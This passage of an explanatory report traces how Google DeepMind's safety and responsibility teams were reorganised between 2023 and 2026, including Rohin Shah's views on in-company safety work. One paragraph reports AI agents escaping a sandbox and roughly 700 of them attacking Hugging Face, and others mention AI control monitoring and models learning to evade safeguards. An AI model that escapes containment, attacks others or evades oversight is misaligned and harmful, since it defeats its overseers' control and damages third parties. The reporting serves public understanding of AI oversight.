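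Dafoe also co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another, and was one of its trustees in July 2024. Thore Graepel, another DeepMind researcher, has since joined the board, according to the foundation's announcement, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. Graepel worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, before leaving for the biotechnology company Altos Labs. He later returned to DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures".

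### Rohin Shah's case for working inside a company

Shah came to DeepMind from the University of California, Berkeley. He did his doctorate there at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in technical work to make AI safe.

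His reasons have a lot to do with how hard it is to change Gemini. The model is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages, running quickly and behaving safely. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, even though Shah thinks it does care about safety. He advises outside researchers to think of companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to spell out exactly what a company should do and why it won't harm anything else the company needs.

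Shah's best example of useful outside research is the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, he said, but Redwood supplied a way to evaluate how well the monitoring works. He expects that in the medium term DeepMind will probably rely on arguments based on AI control to show that using Gemini internally is safe.

Shah also said that his team now needs people who can get an obvious improvement into Gemini more than people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. This partly supports Irving's argument that one more safety researcher at a company adds little, because another person with ideas may not change much if DeepMind already has more ideas than it can use. But an engineer who can get a known fix into the model could still make a difference, and a government institute can't do that job.

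Shah would rather see companies held accountable through expert oversight than through firm promises, because the best course of action keeps changing. He said that two or three years earlier, some people wanted to train models on more alignment research to make the models better at helping with it. Many now want to filter that research out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would now be committed to a bad policy.

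That is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but it is weaker against promising to let outsiders inspect a model or to withhold a dangerous one, because those promises would not go out of date in the same way. Shah's position also helps explain the framework he helped develop, which DeepMind expects to keep revising.

Shah also disagrees with some of the 2023 paper's emphasis. He thinks safety researchers put too much weight on testing before every release, since a model's abilities tend to grow fairly smoothly and developers can roughly predict them. He makes an exception for tests of how a model is inclined to behave, because a small change in training can greatly change that from one version to the next. He said DeepMind runs such tests before any launch, for example to check whether a model will help write a suicide note, and won't launch the model if the results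 are bad enough.

Although Shah leads technical research, he worries more about whether governance can keep up. He expects that AI that can speed up capabilities research could speed up alignment research in much the same way, if companies devote enough computing power to it. Governance needs different skills, and he suspects the people who do it will be reluctant to hand work to AI. If he had to change careers, finding ways to speed up governance would be one of his top two choices.

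### Academic hires in 2026

Two philosophers, Henry Shevlin of Cambridge and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, reportedly joined DeepMind in 2026, but neither appointment is confirmed. GovAI's 2026 page still lists Kasirzadeh, an affiliate, as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. She may have moved anyway, since institutions are often slow to update such pages, as with the Oxford Martin School's outdated title for Dafoe.

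## How the safety teams were reorganized, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's safety staff have also changed managers while staying at the company. Between April 2023 and September 2026, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, put its alignment work under a new director, moved other safety teams in and out, and replaced the chief executive. Google usually explained these changes in a memo to staff, but said less about who would report to whom.

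### The merger with Google Brain

On 20 April 2023 Google moved the Brain team out of Google Research, its general research division, and merged it with DeepMind under Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had been running Google's AI research, left management, according to Fortune (2023). Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of a new scientific board that would oversee the laboratory's research, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Google Brain began reporting to him.

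Pichai's main reason was speed. He expected work to go faster with the company's best researchers and its computing power in one team. Hassabis agreed in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), and added that building capable AI safely would also require faster work, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. He announced no change to any safety team, and no objection from safety staff seems to have become public. Google's Responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, so for another year they were in a different division from the people building Gemini.

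### A new organisation under Anca Dragan

In February 2024 DeepMind formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment and chose Anca Dragan to lead it. Dragan was a computer science professor at Berkeley and had been a research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. She kept her Berkeley laboratory and divided her time between the two jobs. TechCrunch thought people might question her split time and her work for Waymo, whose cars had a troubled record at the time.

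Scalable Alignment, which Geoffrey Irving had led until he left two months earlier, is the only existing team that DeepMind is known to have put into the organisation. The organisation also included a new team for AGI safety, according to *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*, Sumability's summary of TechCrunch's report. Rohin Shah's AGI safety and alignment team is now part of Dragan's organisation, so it may have grown out of that new team. It is unclear whom Dragan reported to, or whether Scalable Alignment had previously reported to the same person.

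Dragan's brief was wider than Irving's. She told TechCrunch that she wanted models to understand people's values better, recognise what they don't know, help people supervise them and resist attacks. The organisation was also supposed to deal with everyday faults such as bad medical advice.

The alignment researchers have since moved closer to the product, though Google never announced this as a reorganization. A Google DeepMind job advertisement online in April 2026, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, put the management of safety projects in the post-training area. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a model how to behave, after it has learned to predict text. The new manager would coordinate both safety work on Gemini and the longer-term AGI research. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their team now concentrated more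 on "landing things in production".

### Responsible AI moves into DeepMind

In early 2024, Google broke up its responsible innovation team, one of the groups that reviewed its AI projects on ethical grounds. The team had about 30 people, and its founder, Jen Gennai, had just left her post as its leader. Google moved 90% of the team to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of the company's services, WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The staff who moved stayed in the global affairs division, which already included both groups.

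In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research, which James Manyika oversaw, to DeepMind, under Hassabis. Pichai told employees in the memo *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same memo he moved Google Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind.

Pichai also mentioned the move to Trust and Safety and said that Google was spending more on AI testing there. He expected the two changes to make it clearer who was accountable for what, and to help lessons pass more quickly between models, products and users. UKTN (2024) interpreted the DeepMind move as a way to build safety research into development. No objection from the teams seems to have become public. Pichai ended the memo by telling employees not to use the company as a personal platform or to "debate politics" at work, which is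 unlikely to have encouraged complaints.

### The change at the top

In 2025 Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai, and moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. He took over DeepMind on 5 August 2026 with the title of senior vice president rather than chief executive. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

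Pichai and Hassabis said they had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to how AGI develops. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that he wanted time for the big picture. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that the laboratory's mission had not changed, but that his main concern was delivering the planned Gemini models.

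At the time, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed the model trailing rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people. Cai linked the reorganization to Google's effort to catch up, but Google didn't give the delay as a reason for replacing Hassabis. Cai's explanation and Google's may both be true, since Hassabis had already handed much of the management of Gemini to his deputies.

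Many staff disliked the change. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said it shifted power from London to California and reduced the laboratory's independence. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that others saw Kavukcuoglu's lesser title as a sign of the same shift. A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research.

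A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, which may be the most important detail for safety staff. His authority presumably covers whether to go ahead with a disputed launch, although Google has not explained how it fits with that of Launch Review, the forum that approves releases. Hassabis also had to balance safety against launches, but Cai reported that he had resisted some projects that could have brought in revenue or helped Google in the AI race, whereas colleagues regarded Kavukcuoglu as more attuned to commercial needs.

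Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has been pushing the company to put more resources into AI that can improve itself without human help. DeepMind's safety rules treat models that speed up AI research as a potentially severe risk. The safety teams may therefore have more to assess while the company is in more of a hurry.

Pichai said that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He did not mention safety, so it is unclear whether Dragan now reports to Kavukcuoglu directly or through someone else. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google's corporate structure. Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about the changes.

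### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that one of the departing groups was the AI responsibility team. According to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), Journal reporter Erin Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change. The team would join global affairs, the lobbying and policy division, in early September. If it was one of the "nontechnical" teams from the August meeting, that label fits poorly, because the team runs weapons-related tests on Google's models.

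Staff told their managers that they would lose some of their independence. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, and Blueprint for Free Speech reports that they feared this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. For example, if testers don't hear early that developers have connected a model to protein-design software, they may keep running last year's test, and the model may pass without anyone checking whether the combination is dangerous. DIGITIMES reported that staff were also worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models.

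Some staff were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Its reasons are not public, though one ordinary explanation is that a team can't do its job in a new division if many of its members stay behind. The requests are better evidence of how seriously staff took the problem than complaints on a message board, because these people were willing to change jobs over it.

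Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This makes some sense if Trust and Safety is still part of global affairs, as it was in 2024, because that team sees how people abuse Google's services. Weapons testers could use that knowledge to design more realistic tests, and could warn Trust and Safety about dangers that no customer has yet tried to exploit.

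Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing power, and that the safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in DeepMind. The article is an automated summary that cites no source, so both claims need confirmation. If the team does keep its access, it could run its tests, but computing power alone would not help it decide what to test for.

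Google gave similar reasons for the 2024 and 2026 moves, since both were meant to bring people closer together. Pichai wanted the Responsible AI teams near the models in 2024, while in 2026 Google wanted the responsibility team near other responsibility teams, even though this took it away from the laboratory that builds the models. Google may have decided that the first arrangement had worked badly or that it had served its purpose, but it does not appear to have said either. It is also unclear how many of the people who left DeepMind in 2026 had arrived in 2024, since DeepMind had responsibility staff of its own.

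### Should evaluators sit with the people who build the models?

The best argument for keeping evaluators and developers together is that evaluators learn more and learn it sooner. If they find a problem during training, developers can still change the model easily. If they find it just before a launch, developers may have to choose between delaying the launch and rushing a fix.

Some dangers also appear before a model reaches customers. In the same week as the news about the responsibility team, OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, the agents had been working in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access, until some of them found a way out. About 700 then took part in the attack. Evaluators who mainly see finished models would struggle to anticipate such an attack.

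The argument for separating evaluators from developers is that a manager under pressure to launch a model shouldn't control the people whose results could delay it. At DeepMind, for example, Gemini was late, and Kavukcuoglu had told everyone that delivering it was his main concern. Evaluators who work with developers every day may also come to share their assumptions. Irving said something similar about his own "AI lab blinders".

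On that argument, taking the responsibility team out of DeepMind could have made it more independent, but Google put it in global affairs. That division has to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with powerful AI, which would be much harder if the team found that Gemini could help somebody build a weapon. The division also has a reason to want honest tests, because a government that caught Google hiding a bad result would be slow to believe its lobbyists again. But that reason is strongest when outsiders are likely to find out, and much of this testing is secret.

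A bank's internal auditors usually report to a committee of the board, partly so that the managers they audit can't control them, and they have a right to see the records they need. Google could similarly guarantee its evaluators access to Gemini's developers and a manager with no stake in the launch date or in lobbying. It is not publicly known whether the responsibility team has any such guarantee.

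The staff's worry about access seems better founded than their worry about independence. Before September they already worked for the organisation whose models they tested, so they had limited independence to lose. Their everyday contact with developers was an advantage, and such contact tends to fade when people move to another division.

There is no public example so far of the team missing or softening a test because of the move. DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model whose precautions Dragan explained publicly in October, still has a chapter on weapons, so someone ran the tests, though perhaps before the transfer.

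### The teams whose position is less clear

The AGI safety and alignment team very probably stayed in DeepMind. On 14 August, after the change of leadership, Google advertised for a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). Dragan was still speaking for DeepMind on safety in mid-October. Neither fact rules out a change in who Shah reports to or in the team's share of computing power.

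Allan Dafoe's team probably belonged to the part of DeepMind run by Tom Lue, its former general counsel. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a profile that was online in May 2026, gives his title as vice president of frontier AI global affairs and lists legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams among his responsibilities. If Dafoe's team was one of them, DeepMind's governance researchers already shared a boss with its policy staff months before the responsibility team moved. Lue's teams would also seem to fit the "nontechnical" label in August, but there is no public confirmation that Google moved them or that Dafoe's researchers went too.

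Helen King's position since September is not public either. As vice president for responsibility, she would have been a natural choice to lead the team in its new division. She also co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. If she moved with the team and stayed on as co-chair, one of the two people chairing the laboratory's internal reviews would now work outside the laboratory. If she stepped down, DeepMind would have needed a new co-chair, and it does not seem to have announced one.

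DeepMind's employees could answer some of these questions but may not be free to. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that staff in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say about AI.
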